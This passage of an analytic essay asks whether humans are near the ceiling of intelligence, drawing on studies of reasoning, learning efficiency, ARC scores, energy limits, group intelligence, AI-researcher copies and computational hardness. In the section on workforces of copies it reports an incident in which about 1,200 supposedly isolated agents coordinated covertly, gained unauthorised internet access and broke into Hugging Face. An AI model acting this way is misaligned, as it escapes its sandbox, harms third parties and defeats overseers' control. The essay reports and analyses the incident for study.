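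Edward Vul and colleagues, in *One and Done?* (2014), made a similar case for deciding after very little thought. Suppose, for example, that option A has a 70% chance of being right and option B has 30%. A person doesn't know these odds but can imagine outcomes one at a time, each with a 70% chance of favouring A. Someone who goes by a single imagined outcome is right 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). Going by the majority of three raises this to 61%, and calculating exactly would raise it to 70%.

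Suppose a right answer earns a point and a wrong one loses a point. People who imagine one outcome before deciding then earn 0.16 points per decision on average, and those who imagine three earn 0.23. If imagining each outcome takes one second and acting on the decision takes another, those who imagine one outcome earn 0.080 points per second, while those who imagine three earn only 0.057. If acting takes ten seconds, those who imagine three earn more, at 0.0175 points per second against 0.0145. How much thought is worthwhile depends on what else a person could do with the time.

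The time and effort that thinking takes are a good explanation of why sensible people make systematic errors. But they have to be measured separately, because an analyst who chooses their values after seeing the behaviour can make almost any bias look optimal. The explanation is also a poor defence of bail decisions, where a mistake can keep someone in jail for weeks and a few more minutes of thought would be a small burden by comparison.

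Even where the defence succeeds, it supports the case that machines could do better than people. A person who needs a second to imagine each outcome has a different best strategy from a program that can go through a million in that time. In the example, the program would be right 70% of the time instead of 58%, and 70% is the most the evidence allows.

The formulas in the studies by Grove and colleagues needed no advanced AI, and hospitals and schools could use them as soon as someone had worked them out. Humanity could therefore largely close the gap the studies reveal with tools it already has. This makes the studies strong evidence about unaided experts but weaker evidence of a limit on H(T).

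### Learning from few examples

François Chollet, who created the ARC tests of reasoning, has made the best-known argument that humans are close to an optimum. He argued against an intelligence explosion in a 2017 essay. Towell's essay quotes and answers a later social-media post, from no later than April 2026, in which Chollet called intelligence "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound". The ratio is how efficiently a system converts experience into skill at new tasks. *ARC-AGI*, a page by ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the tests, likewise defines intelligence by how efficiently a system learns skills for unfamiliar tasks.

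Chollet concluded that improving intelligence is more like "making the ball rounder" than building a taller tower. A ball can only be so round, so improvements eventually become marginal, and he thinks humans are already fairly near that point. He grants that machines are faster and remember more, but says people can get most of those advantages from external tools.

The usual example of a theoretically ideal learner is Solomonoff induction, which covers every explanation a computer program could express and gives more weight to the shorter ones. No computer can run it, so nobody can measure how far people fall short of it in general. Chollet's claim that the distance is small is a judgement based on how quickly people pick up new tasks.

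In a few simple cases, the best use of the evidence is easy to calculate. The psychologist Ward Edwards described one in *Conservatism in Human Information Processing* (1968). One bag holds 70% red chips and 30% blue, and another holds the reverse. Someone picks a bag at random and draws 12 chips, putting each one back, and 8 are red and 4 blue. Each red chip multiplies the odds of the mostly red bag by 7/3 and each blue chip divides them by the same amount, so the odds are

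(7/3)^(8−4) ≈ 30 to 1,

or a probability of about 97%. Most people say between 70% and 80%. An answer of 75% means odds of 3 to 1, which is what a perfect reasoner would conclude from an excess of only 1.3 red chips instead of 4. Edwards found that people needed between two and five observations to change their minds as much as one should have. In other experiments people make too much of weak evidence, so this isn't a general measure of human learning. But it does show a substantial gap on a task where the optimum is known.

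Towell accepts that people are close to optimal at learning from little data. He objects that this is only one dimension of intelligence, and that human minds are close to optimal only on the kinds of problem their ancestors faced. He relies on the No Free Lunch theorem, which states that no learning method beats every other when the results are averaged over all possible problems. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, use the same theorem to argue that human intelligence is specialised. They point out that even Magnus Carlsen plays chess poorly compared with computers.

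The theorem is too weak for Towell's argument because it averages over every logically possible problem, and in most of them the past is no guide to the future. One method could beat another on every problem that anyone will ever meet and still have the same average, because it loses on problems that never arise. So the theorem cannot guarantee that humans do badly on any particular real problem. The chess example is better evidence because it shows people falling far short on an actual task. Chollet could reply that an engine needs millions of practice games to play that well, so its superior play does not make it a better learner.

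The human advantage in learning is clearest in language. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt et al., 2023) reports that children learn a language from fewer than 100 million words. Meta trained Llama 3, a family of language models released in 2024, on 15.6 trillion tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Four tokens make roughly three words, so Llama 3 was trained on more than 100,000 times as many words as a child hears.

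This ratio exaggerates the difference. A language model learns law, programming and dozens of languages along with English grammar, which no child does. Warstadt's team held a contest for models trained on at most 100 million words, and on the contest's language tests, the best entry beat some models trained on trillions of words. Part of the gap therefore comes from how companies train their models rather than from how much text the models need.

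Children also learn from more than words. According to Zheng and Meister, the nerve from one eye can carry up to about 100 million bits per second. By the age of four, after some 16,000 waking hours, a child could have received about 6 × 10^15 bits through it. The text used to train Llama 3 is about 5 × 10^14 bits, less than a tenth as much. But most of what a child sees is repetitive, and children born blind still learn to speak, so vision cannot account for most of the difference. If Zheng and Meister are right that people take in only 10 bits per second, humans are very efficient learners, because even a century without sleep would give them less than 4 gigabytes. The genome adds at most 0.8 gigabytes, though evolution needed an enormous number of trials to arrive at it.

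The ARC tests used to support the same conclusion. Towell wrote that people score about 85% on ARC and that AI systems do much worse. That is no longer true of the original version, on which ARC Prize verified a score of 97.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in July 2026. In the newer ARC-AGI-3, the player has to work out what to do in unfamiliar interactive environments. People can solve all of them, but the best model scored about 0.5% when the test came out in March 2026.

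Six months later, ARC Prize reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) that OpenAI's model scored 62.7% with the standard software for connecting models to the test. It scored 99.9% with different software, which includes features OpenAI designed to help the model manage its context. People still lead on the standard version, which ARC Prize uses to compare models. But the second result suggests that much of that lead comes from keeping track of what has happened so far, which is not where a near-optimal learner's advantage would be expected to lie.

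Neither score measures how far a machine could surpass people. Humans can solve every environment in the test, so it cannot show a machine doing much better than they do. The model had also read far more before the test than any person could, so a high score does not show that it would learn as well from a child's experience.

### Evolution, genes and neurons

Many people who expect superintelligence, including Nick Bostrom in *Superintelligence* (2014), argue that humans are barely clever enough to have built a civilisation. Evolution increased the intelligence of human ancestors over millions of years, and on that timescale civilisation appeared almost as soon as a species could manage it. Humans would then be near the minimum intelligence needed for civilisation, which would support Chalmers's doubt that they are also near the maximum possible.

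The timing is weaker evidence than it seems, because *Homo sapiens* is about 300,000 years old and farming is only about 12,000. If people had the necessary intelligence for most of that time, something else delayed farming, perhaps the climate, low population or the slow build-up of knowledge. The argument gives a reason not to assume that human intelligence is the maximum possible, but it can't show how much higher the maximum could be.

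Even if small biological differences separate an average person from Einstein, it does not follow that small changes would produce someone far beyond Einstein, as Grace (2015) explains in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*. She compares people to rocket cars that look alike but have very different top speeds. Fixing a slow car's fuel tank might take an afternoon, while designing the first rocket car might have taken centuries. Human differences may be similar, because harmful mutations appear in every generation and natural selection removes them only gradually. People would therefore vary in intelligence however hard it was to improve on the basic design.

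Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* takes up Grace's idea and considers whether the range of human ability might be very wide, perhaps as wide as the gap between an average person and a mouse. This would help explain why chess programs took decades to progress from the level of the worst human players to that of the best. Scott Alexander finds the idea hard to believe but has no better explanation. If harmful mutations cause much of the variation, the best human minds show what the present design can do when little has gone wrong with it, which leaves open how well a different design could work.

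Geneticists can estimate part of the remaining room by asking what would happen if people had more of the gene variants that already go with higher test scores. Carl Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, considered parents who create several embryos by IVF and choose the one with the highest predicted IQ. They assumed that predictions for embryos of the same parents would vary with a standard deviation of 7.5 IQ points. The expected gain is then

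7.5 × (expected highest value among n draws from a standard normal distribution).

For the best of 2 embryos, this factor is 0.56 and the gain is 4.2 points. For the best of 10, the factor is 1.54 and the gain is 11.5 points, and for the best of 100, the factor is 2.51 and the gain is 18.8 points. Going from 10 embryos to 100 adds only about 7 points. Selection over several generations could achieve more, because each generation would produce new combinations of genes to choose from.

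Ehud Karavani and colleagues tested the idea in *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (2019) and found that real predictions were much weaker than this. They estimated that the highest-scoring embryo would gain only about 2.5 IQ points over the average. Better genetic data should raise the figure. But the question here depends on how much useful variation exists, which a poor predictor does not reduce.

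According to Slate Star Codex, the physicist Stephen Hsu (2014) calculated that genetic engineering could in principle produce people a hundred standard deviations above average in intelligence. A simple model gives the same number. Suppose 10,000 gene variants affect intelligence, each adds the same amount, and each person independently has a one-half probability of having each variant. The average person then has 5,000 of them, and the standard deviation is √10,000/2 = 50. Someone with all 10,000 would be 5,000/50 = 100 standard deviations above average.

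The model assumes that the effects of genetic variants keep adding up far beyond anything observed. Breeders have pushed some traits, such as the oil content of maize, well outside their original range, so the assumption isn't absurd for moderate changes. But variants that help on their own may be useless or harmful together, and some may damage health. An IQ score also reflects a person's rank among other people, so it is unclear what someone with an IQ of 1,000 could do. The calculation makes it likely that current humans are well below the intelligence the best human genome would produce, but it can't be used to estimate how far below.

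At some point the neurons themselves would become an obstacle. *The Limits of Intelligence* (Douglas Fox, Scientific American, 2011) describes the trade-offs. Larger brains need longer connections, which delay signals. Thicker axons, the fibres that carry signals between neurons, are faster, but doubling their width doubles their energy use and speeds up signals by only about 40%. The brain already uses 20% of the body's energy at rest, although it makes up only 2% of the body's weight.

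Shrinking the parts avoids this problem only up to a point. Neurons create electrical pulses using ion channels, tiny valves that heat can open by accident. These errors average out across large numbers of channels, but a thin axon has few. The neuroscientist Simon Laughlin and his collaborators calculated that axons become too noisy to work at a diameter of about 150 to 200 nanometres. The brain's thinnest axons probably already fire by accident about six times a second, and slightly thinner ones would do so more than 100 times a second. Fox also reports that bees, octopuses, crows and mammals have strikingly similar circuits for some tasks, which may mean evolution has little left to improve.

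Laughlin expects diminishing returns, not a hard limit. Even if evolution has found the best arrangement of neurons, it could work only with the parts it had. Engineers can replace a component that reaches its limit with a completely different one.

### Energy and Landauer's limit

The brain runs on about 20 watts, which is less than many light bulbs use. Whether it is close to a physical limit depends partly on Landauer's principle, which sets the minimum energy needed to erase one bit:

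E = kT ln 2,

where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. The reason is that erasing a bit reduces two possible states to one, and the lost disorder has to go somewhere as heat. At room temperature E is about 3 × 10^−21 joules, so one joule can erase roughly 3 × 10^20 bits.

Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a rough research note, turns this into a limit for computer chips. An operation on two 8-bit numbers that produces one 8-bit result loses at least 8 bits. Forethought allows for some intermediate steps and rounds this up to 10. The limit is then

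3 × 10^20 / 10 = 3 × 10^19 operations per joule.

Current chips manage about 10^13, so they could become about 3 million times more efficient, or 6.5 orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Forethought cites an estimate by the research organisation Epoch AI that the present way of making chips allows an improvement of about 200 times, or a little over two orders of magnitude.

The limit depends heavily on the assumptions. A multiplier built from ordinary logic gates erases bits at many intermediate steps. If one operation takes 1,000 erasures instead of 10, the limit falls to 3 × 10^17 operations per joule. Landauer's minimum also assumes slow, delicate operations. To keep heat from flipping a bit more than once in 10^15 tries, a simple switch needs an energy barrier of about 35 kT. If each erasure also uses that much energy, about 50 times the minimum, the limit falls to 6 × 10^15, only about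 600 times better than today. But reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, could in principle exceed Forethought's figure.

The brain's energy efficiency can be roughly compared with that of chips. Forethought assumes that a human lifetime of learning takes about 10^24 operations. Over 30 years, or about 10^9 seconds, that is 10^15 operations per second. At 20 watts, the brain would perform 5 × 10^13 operations per joule, about five times as many as current chips. That would be 600,000 times below Forethought's limit but only 120 times below the stricter one.

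Eliezer Yudkowsky gave a figure close to the first in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), estimating that the brain is about half a million times less energy-efficient than the thermodynamic limit allows. Jacob Cannell disagreed in *Brain Efficiency: Much More than You Wanted to Know* (2022). He argued that the Landauer minimum is the wrong comparison because a practical computer must work reliably and quickly, and must also move information from place to place. His model treats a wire as a row of tiny tiles, each of which spends energy to pass a bit to the next. The energy needed therefore grows with distance, and in this model a brain full of long connections is close to the best possible efficiency.

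Critics focused on Cannell's claim about wires. DaemonicSigil, a pseudonymous writer, argued in *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* (2023) that no law of physics requires a fixed amount of energy for each nanometre a bit travels. Light in an optical fibre, for instance, travels a long way without needing more energy at every nanometre. If the critics are right, Cannell has described the limits of a certain kind of hardware, which would still matter to engineers who have to use it but would not apply to computation in general.

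### Near-optimal for a brain, near-optimal for any system

Cannell claimed only that the brain is about as good as a conventional learning machine can be with 10 watts of power, no better cooling than a head allows and a human lifetime of experience. In the argument's terms, he compared human performance with O(T,R) for a brain's R. Laughlin's work on noisy axons and Lieder and Griffiths's defense of certain biases also concern what is best for a brain given its parts and energy supply. All these claims could be true even if the optimum for a machine with a larger budget is far higher.

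A 100-megawatt data centre uses 5 million times as much power as a brain, so it could be a thousand times less energy-efficient and still do 5,000 times as much computation. How much this would improve an AI's answers depends on how steeply the computation needed rises with performance.

If Chollet is right that people learn from a few examples almost as well as possible, then a machine given the same examples cannot do much better, however much power or hardware it has. In many fields the machine could gather more examples, or learn from the experience of thousands of copies at once. But when a new disease has infected only ten people, no more data exists. On a task like that, Chollet's view implies that a superintelligence might do little better than a good doctor, while Edwards's experiments suggest that the doctor may be using less than half of the information in those ten cases.

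## What it takes to exceed humanity as a whole

A program that diagnoses better than any doctor might still do worse than a good hospital, where specialists compare opinions, laboratories run tests and everyone draws on a century of published trials. Humanity's joint performance, H(T), is at least as high as the best individual's score if people know who that individual is, because they could give that person the task and not interfere. How much higher it is depends on what people gain and lose by working together.

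### What groups gain and lose

When several people estimate the same quantity, some guess too high and others too low, so their errors partly cancel in the average. Suppose that n people make errors that average out to zero over many questions. Each person's error has variance σ² (the average squared error), and any two people's errors have correlation ρ. To get the variance of the group's average, add up all the variances and covariances and divide by n²:

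(nσ² + n(n−1)ρσ²) / n² = σ²(ρ + (1−ρ)/n).

If the errors are independent, ρ is 0 and the variance falls to σ²/n. If a hundred people each typically misjudge the height of a tower by 10 metres, their average would then typically be off by only 1 metre. But people's errors are correlated, because they share teachers, newspapers and optical illusions. With ρ = 0.2 the variance is 100 × (0.2 + 0.8/100) = 20.8, so the typical error is about 4.6 metres. Adding another million people would reduce it only to 4.5, because the first ρ in the formula does not shrink as the group grows. However large this crowd gets, it is never more accurate than 1/ρ = 5 independent people, and a single expert with a typical error of 4 metres is more accurate than the whole crowd.

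Averaging is probably the smallest benefit humanity gets from having many people. People also divide the work, so the engineers who design an airliner's engines don't need to understand its landing gear. And they keep records, which let a student learn in a year what physicists took two centuries to discover. The 1/ρ limit on averaging doesn't apply to either of these gains, because people are no longer all doing the same job.

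The losses also grow with size. A group of 10 has 45 pairs of people who might need to talk, and a group of 10,000 has about 50 million. Organisations avoid most of these conversations by adding managers. With ten people under each manager, 10,000 workers need 1,111 managers in four layers, and each layer can delay or distort what it passes on. People also repeat each other's work without knowing it, wait for each other and disagree about the goal. Fred Brooks, who managed large software projects at IBM, concluded in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that adding people to a late project makes it later, because newcomers take up the time of those who already understand it.

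### Champions against crowds

In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the highest-rated chess player in the world, played one game over the internet against more than 50,000 people from over 75 countries. Four young tournament players recommended moves to the crowd, called the World Team, which played whichever move got the most votes. Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months.

The World Team played far better than its average member. Irina Krush, a 15-year-old who was one of the four analysts, found a strong tenth move that nobody had played in a recorded game. She also kept a tree of the analysis others posted, so everyone could see which ideas had already been refuted. Voters followed her recommendation on every move from the 10th to the 50th, and tablebases later showed that the position was still a draw after move 50. The team lost the draw on move 54, when it again followed Krush although the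 other three analysts had all suggested moves that would have kept it. Because so many voters relied on one person's analysis, their errors had little chance to cancel out.

In *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) points out that Kasparov's brain won the game against thousands of times as much brain matter. He infers that human minds combine inefficiently, presumably because speech connects them so slowly, and that a system doesn't need a thousand times one person's processing power to beat a thousand people.

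The second inference holds for this game, but the contest was less lopsided than it sounds. Kasparov read the World Team's public discussion during the game, sometimes consulted two other players, and said he had spent more time analysing this game than any other. The World Team used chess software.

Another crowd did better in 2025, when about 143,000 people held Magnus Carlsen to a draw over six and a half weeks (Michigan Public, 2025). They played freestyle chess, which shuffles the pieces' starting squares and so makes memorised openings nearly useless. TarjeiJS reports in *Magnus Carlsen Held To Draw By 143,000 Players* that Carlsen thought the crowd had played "very, very sound chess", though not always the most enterprising moves. Anatoly Karpov had easily beaten an online crowd in 1996, when the voters had no team of analysts to advise them. Organisation may therefore matter more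 than size, although three games against three different champions can't establish that.

Choosing a chess move is hard to divide into separate jobs, so even a huge crowd may do no better than a champion. On tasks like this, beating the best individual comes close to beating humanity. Building a computer chip is at the other extreme, because no individual can do it.

### Do groups have a general intelligence?

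Some psychologists think groups differ in a general ability, much as individuals differ in IQ. Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010), in *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, gave a range of tasks to 699 people in groups of two to five. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on others, and a single statistical factor, which they called c, accounted for much of the variance. *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks* puts the share at 43–44%. The correlation between c and the members' average intelligence was only 0.15. Groups scored higher when their members were good at reading emotions and took equal turns speaking.

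Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson reanalysed data from six samples and concluded that the evidence did not support a general factor. Woolley, Kim and Malone (2018) answered this criticism in *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups*. Most worrying for the theory, *g versus c* (Rowe, Hattie and Hester, 2021) found that every attempt by Woolley and her collaborators to reproduce the factor had succeeded, while every independent attempt had partly or completely failed.

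Rowe and colleagues also pooled the studies that tested whether c predicts how a group does on a further task. Across 857 groups, the correlation was 0.26. In the smaller set of studies that also measured individual IQ, members' average IQ correlated with performance at only 0.06, but three earlier meta-analyses had put that figure at about 0.28. About 80% of the studies were too small to detect such correlations reliably. According to *High-performing teams*, Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta found that members' IQ accounted for around 80% of the differences between groups.

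This dispute has little bearing on the size of H(T). The experiments compare small groups with each other, usually for no more than an hour or two, so they cannot measure how far a laboratory or an industry outperforms its best member. But if Woolley's team is right, a group of people can improve a good deal without cleverer members, and the same might be true of a group of machines.

### Chollet's argument from civilisation

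In his 2017 essay against an intelligence explosion, François Chollet argues that most human intelligence now lies outside the brain, in books, computers, mathematics and institutions, and that each brain is one module in this larger civilisation. A gifted person born 10,000 years ago would have had no writing and few ideas to build on. People with exceptionally high IQs do not achieve exceptional control over the world, which he takes as evidence that circumstances limit them more than their brains do.

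Chollet applied the same reasoning to AI, arguing that no individual could build a superhuman AI but that civilisation may eventually build one. A single AI that surpassed any individual could, like a gifted person, add to civilisation's work but could not by itself build something greater than itself. He also argued that civilisation has long been improving its own problem-solving, and that progress has been roughly linear because bottlenecks appear elsewhere whenever one part improves.

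In his MIRI reply, Yudkowsky suggests that this argument would need a general rule that when civilisation puts great effort into a problem, no single agent can get much further alone. Chess and Go are counterexamples. Go players had accumulated knowledge over many generations, and AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that started with only the rules, surpassed all of it after three days of playing against itself. Anyone who still applies the rule to AI design would need to explain how AI design differs from Go.

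A plausible answer is that the Go program had a perfect simulator and an undisputed score. AI designers can also test many changes quickly and measure the results, but testing an idea at full scale may require an expensive training run that lasts months. So the counterexample refutes the general rule but doesn't show that AI research will follow the same course as Go.

Yudkowsky also rejects the evidence from gifted people. Einstein's brain was not 100 times larger or 10,000 times faster than other people's, so the achievements of the most gifted humans reveal little about what such a difference would do. Yudkowsky suggests imagining AI researchers who think 1,000 times faster but still have to run experiments on ordinary computers. The experiments would hold them back, but he would still expect progress to speed up, perhaps by a factor of 50, though that number is a guess. If Chollet were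 right that brains were never a significant bottleneck in designing AI, progress would hardly speed up at all.

The computer scientist Boaz Barak agrees with Chollet that the people who changed history rarely did so by intelligence alone. He disagrees with Chollet about the pace of science, which he thinks has been accelerating because scientists use their discoveries to make better tools. Barak accepts that a simulated population of average humans would speed up discovery if it were larger and faster than the real one, but he expects progress to come instead from people continuing to improve their tools. He sees no benefit in treating computer systems as a new species.

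Chollet is right that a machine must do more than outthink one person to exceed H(T). But civilisation's books, software and measurements are available to the machine too, so they count on both sides. A machine cannot simply download the part of civilisation that exists in working organisations, such as a chip factory whose staff know how to fix faults that nobody has written down. The machine's side can also include more than one agent.

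### A workforce of copies

A human researcher needs more than twenty years of upbringing and education, and most of that skill disappears when they die. A company can copy a trained model onto as many computers as it can afford, and every copy starts with all the skills of the original. Copies can work from a shared memory, and developers can train the next version on what thousands of them have learned. The copies can also run day and night, at speeds faster than human thought.

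Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate how large such a workforce could be. The 22 authors include employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft as well as academics. They estimate that OpenAI has enough computing capacity to generate about 10^13 tokens a day. On a test of AI research tasks, models produced an average of 5 × 10^5 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, or one working day. Dividing one by the other gives

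10^13 / (5 × 10^5) = 2 × 10^7,

or 20 million researchers. Allowing for an error of a factor of ten either way, the range is 2 million to 200 million. Leading AI companies now employ only thousands of researchers, so Chan and colleagues conclude that one developer's computers could support the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers.

The estimate explicitly assumes that AI reaches expert level at AI research and that running it takes about as much computation as running today's systems. Neither assumption is certain. If expert work took 100 times as much computation per day, the 20 million would shrink to 200,000, which is still far more than the number of AI researchers at any company. The calculation also assumes that all of OpenAI's capacity for generating text goes to research, though OpenAI now has to serve its customers with that capacity as well.

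Even if both conditions hold, 20 million researchers would not produce 10,000 times as much as 2,000 do. Chan and colleagues note that extra researchers may duplicate each other's efforts, that the most valuable research may be hard to split up, and that mediocre researchers, however many, may be unable to replace one genius. If output grew with the square root of the number of researchers, for example, 10,000 times as many would produce 100 times as much. And if a twentieth of the work had to be done in sequence at its present speed, the whole could go at most 20 times faster. Faster thinking could shorten some of those steps, but it would not shorten a long training run.

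Chan and colleagues describe an incident that suggests large numbers of AI agents can cooperate without anyone designing the arrangement. OpenAI had set roughly 1,200 agents to work on a test of hacking skills, supposedly in isolation from each other. The agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, gained unauthorised internet access and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. But breaking into a computer system has a clear sign of success, and the incident does not show how much 1,200 agents can add to a long research project.

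### When every copy makes the same mistake

The formula for averaging explains why copies may be worth less than their number suggests. Suppose that the errors of any two copies have a correlation of 0.6, compared with 0.2 for two people. A million copies would then be worth 1/0.6 ≈ 1.7 independent judges, and a million people would be worth 5. The machines could still win by being more accurate individually, but one copy's typical error would have to be less than

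√(0.2/0.6) ≈ 58%

of one person's. The correlations are invented for the example, and the real ones will vary from task to task.

Using different models may not solve the problem, because they often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), by Elliot Kim and colleagues, compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. If a question has four options and wrong answers are spread evenly, chance would produce agreement a third of the time. The more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when different companies had built them. People's errors are also correlated, so it matters whether models' errors are more correlated than people's, but few studies have measured both on the same task.

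Shared weaknesses can also undermine a search for something new. Suppose a model solves 1% of attempts at a set of hard problems, and that a correct solution is easy to recognise. If every attempt at every problem has an independent 1% chance, 500 copies will solve a given problem with probability

1 − 0.99^500 ≈ 99%.

But the same average would result if every copy solved the same 1% of problems and always failed on the rest. In that case, 500 copies would solve no more than one does. Real systems fall between these extremes, because copies can take different approaches but have the same gaps in what they learned. Human researchers have different teachers and obsessions, and this variety may help humanity more than any individual's speed.

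### Open problems in mathematics

Most benchmarks cannot show that a machine has exceeded humanity, because people already knew the answers when they wrote the questions. Open problems avoid this limitation because nobody has solved them yet. Epoch AI's FrontierMath Erdős set (September 2026) uses 68 open problems associated with Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who posed hundreds of questions.

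Humanity might have been able to solve one of these problems even if an AI solved it first. Generations of mathematicians have failed to solve some Erdős problems, but others have received little attention. Genewein and colleagues' test of superintelligence allows the human side far more effort than most open problems in mathematics have received.

It can even be hard to tell whether a problem is open. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who runs the website that lists them, replied that the model had found existing papers he had not known about. He listed a problem as open when he personally knew of no solution. The model had done something humanity is bad at, keeping track of what people have already worked out, but it had not surpassed humanity's mathematics.

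OpenAI made a much larger claim on 6 October 2026, when it published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many include proofs in Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI says that results without such a proof could contain errors. A Lean proof makes a false step very unlikely, but mathematicians still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the manuscript's claim, that the result is new and that it matters. Referees often need months for one difficult paper, so independent review of the collection has hardly begun.

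If the results hold up, they will be strong evidence that a machine can exceed what mathematicians had achieved together on many specific questions. But mathematics is an especially favourable field for machines, because a computer can try a huge number of approaches and discard those the proof checker rejects.

### Forecasting against the crowd

Forecasting tournaments compare machines directly with a human collective on events that haven't happened yet, so nobody can look up the answers. The usual measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it did not), so lower scores are better.

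The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench continually compares forecasts by people and language models. In October 2025, the median forecast of a group of superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments, scored about 0.081, adjusted for question difficulty, where lower is better. The best language model scored about 0.101. Models had overtaken the median forecast of the general public, and the institute extrapolated that they would match the superforecasters around late 2026. Newer models may have closed the gap already.

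A machine that beat the superforecasters' median would exceed a strong human group, but the group might still improve the machine's forecasts. Suppose the machine's typical error is 8 and the human group's is 10. The best weighted average of the two beats the machine alone whenever the correlation between their errors is below 8/10. With a correlation of 0.3, the combination has a typical error of about 7.1. Humans would stop being useful only if their errors were very similar to the machine's or much larger. This is why the test that Genewein and colleagues dropped, which requires that a large group of humans can add nothing, is much harder to pass than A(T) > H(T).

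### Research without an answer key

Machines have done less well when experts must judge the quality of the work. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the original authors rejected both resulting papers. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got a similar result.

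Two papers are a small sample, and researchers may judge another answer to their own question harshly. Chan and colleagues cite more favourable results. One automated system generated ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop, though workshops can have laxer standards than the main conference. AI systems have also found better solutions to one problem in AI safety research than human experts did. However, GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days.

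The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study fell short of the original authors, who were small teams and so a standard far below H(T). Their failure also affects how useful millions of agents would be. In mathematics, a developer can run a million attempts and use a proof checker to find the correct ones. If agents can't tell a worthwhile research paper from a poor one, a million attempts mostly produce more papers for people to read, and human judgement again limits what the agents can achieve.

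## What computational hardness rules out and what it does not

Planning delivery routes, scheduling flights and checking software for errors become much harder as the problems get bigger. If most important tasks are like this, a machine could be far more intelligent than people and still achieve only a little more, because each further gain would require much more computation than the one before. This objection challenges premise 2, that the room above the human level is large enough to matter.

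### How computer scientists measure difficulty

Computer scientists describe a problem's difficulty by how the number of steps needed to solve it grows with the size of the input. They usually quote the worst case, which is the largest number of steps a method needs on any input of a given size. A method can be fast on almost every input and still have a very slow worst case because of a few exceptions.

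The travelling salesman problem is to find the shortest route that visits every city once and returns to the start. With n cities there are (n−1)!/2 possible routes, so a computer that checks a billion routes a second would need about two years for 20 cities and about 10 million years for 25. A faster method builds long routes out of the best short ones and takes roughly n² × 2^n steps. At a billion steps a second, it solves the problem for 20 cities in less than a second. But the number of steps still more than doubles with every extra city, and 60 cities would take over 100,000 years.

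P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some method can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size n, such as n² or n³. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a method that fast can check a proposed solution. For example, it is easy to check that a given route visits every city on a list and is shorter than 1,000 kilometres, even if such a route is hard to find. The hardest problems in NP are called NP-complete, and a fast method for any one of them would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Finding the shortest route that visits every city is NP-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as the NP-complete problems.

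Nobody has proved that P and NP are different. Aaronson, in *My 116-page survey article on P vs. NP*, considers it reasonable to conjecture both that they are and that someone can prove it. Either answer might have less practical effect than the question's fame suggests. A method that takes n^100 steps counts as fast because n^100 is a polynomial, although it needs about 10^30 steps when n is 2. A proof that P ≠ NP would rule out fast methods for the hardest cases, but it would not show that the number of steps has to grow as steeply as 2^n.

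The benefit of extra computation depends on how fast the computation required grows with the size of the problem. Suppose one system can solve problems with at most 50 items, and a second system uses the same method with more computation.

| Cost grows as | Size with 1,000 times the computation | Size with a million times |
|---|---|---|
| 2^n | 60 | 70 |
| n³ | 500 | 5,000 |
| n² | about 1,580 | 50,000 |

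Each 1,000-fold increase in computation adds only ten items to the solvable size in the first row, while in the other rows it multiplies the solvable size by the cube root or square root of the increase.

### The case that extra intelligence buys little

The science-fiction writer Ramez Naam applies this reasoning to machines that design their own successors in *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*. He starts from chemistry, where predicting exactly how a molecule behaves requires solving the Schrödinger equation. This is out of reach for systems with more than a few electrons, so chemists use approximations. The fastest approximations are also the least accurate, and their computing time grows as N², where N is the size of the system.

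Naam argues that self-improvement would soon fade if designing minds is also an N² problem. An AI twice as intelligent as the whole team that built it would design a successor 40% more intelligent than itself. The next generation would gain only 19%, and the gains would keep shrinking, so intelligence would level off at twice that of the first AI.

These figures follow if every generation has the same time and resources, its ability as a designer is proportional to its intelligence I, and designing a mind of intelligence I costs I². With the team's intelligence set at 1, the rule is

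I_new = 2 × √I_old,

where the 2 is there so that the team's first AI has an intelligence of 2. The generations after it reach 2.83, 3.36 and 3.67, and none ever passes 4.

The ceiling depends on an assumption that Naam does not defend, which is that each generation designs its successor from scratch. Suppose that each one instead adds its work to everything done before. The rule is then

I_new² = I_old² + 4 × I_old,

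and the sequence becomes 2, 3.46, 5.09, 6.80. Later generations gain nearly 2 units each, without end. The percentage gains still shrink, so Naam would be right that there is no runaway, but there would be no ceiling either.

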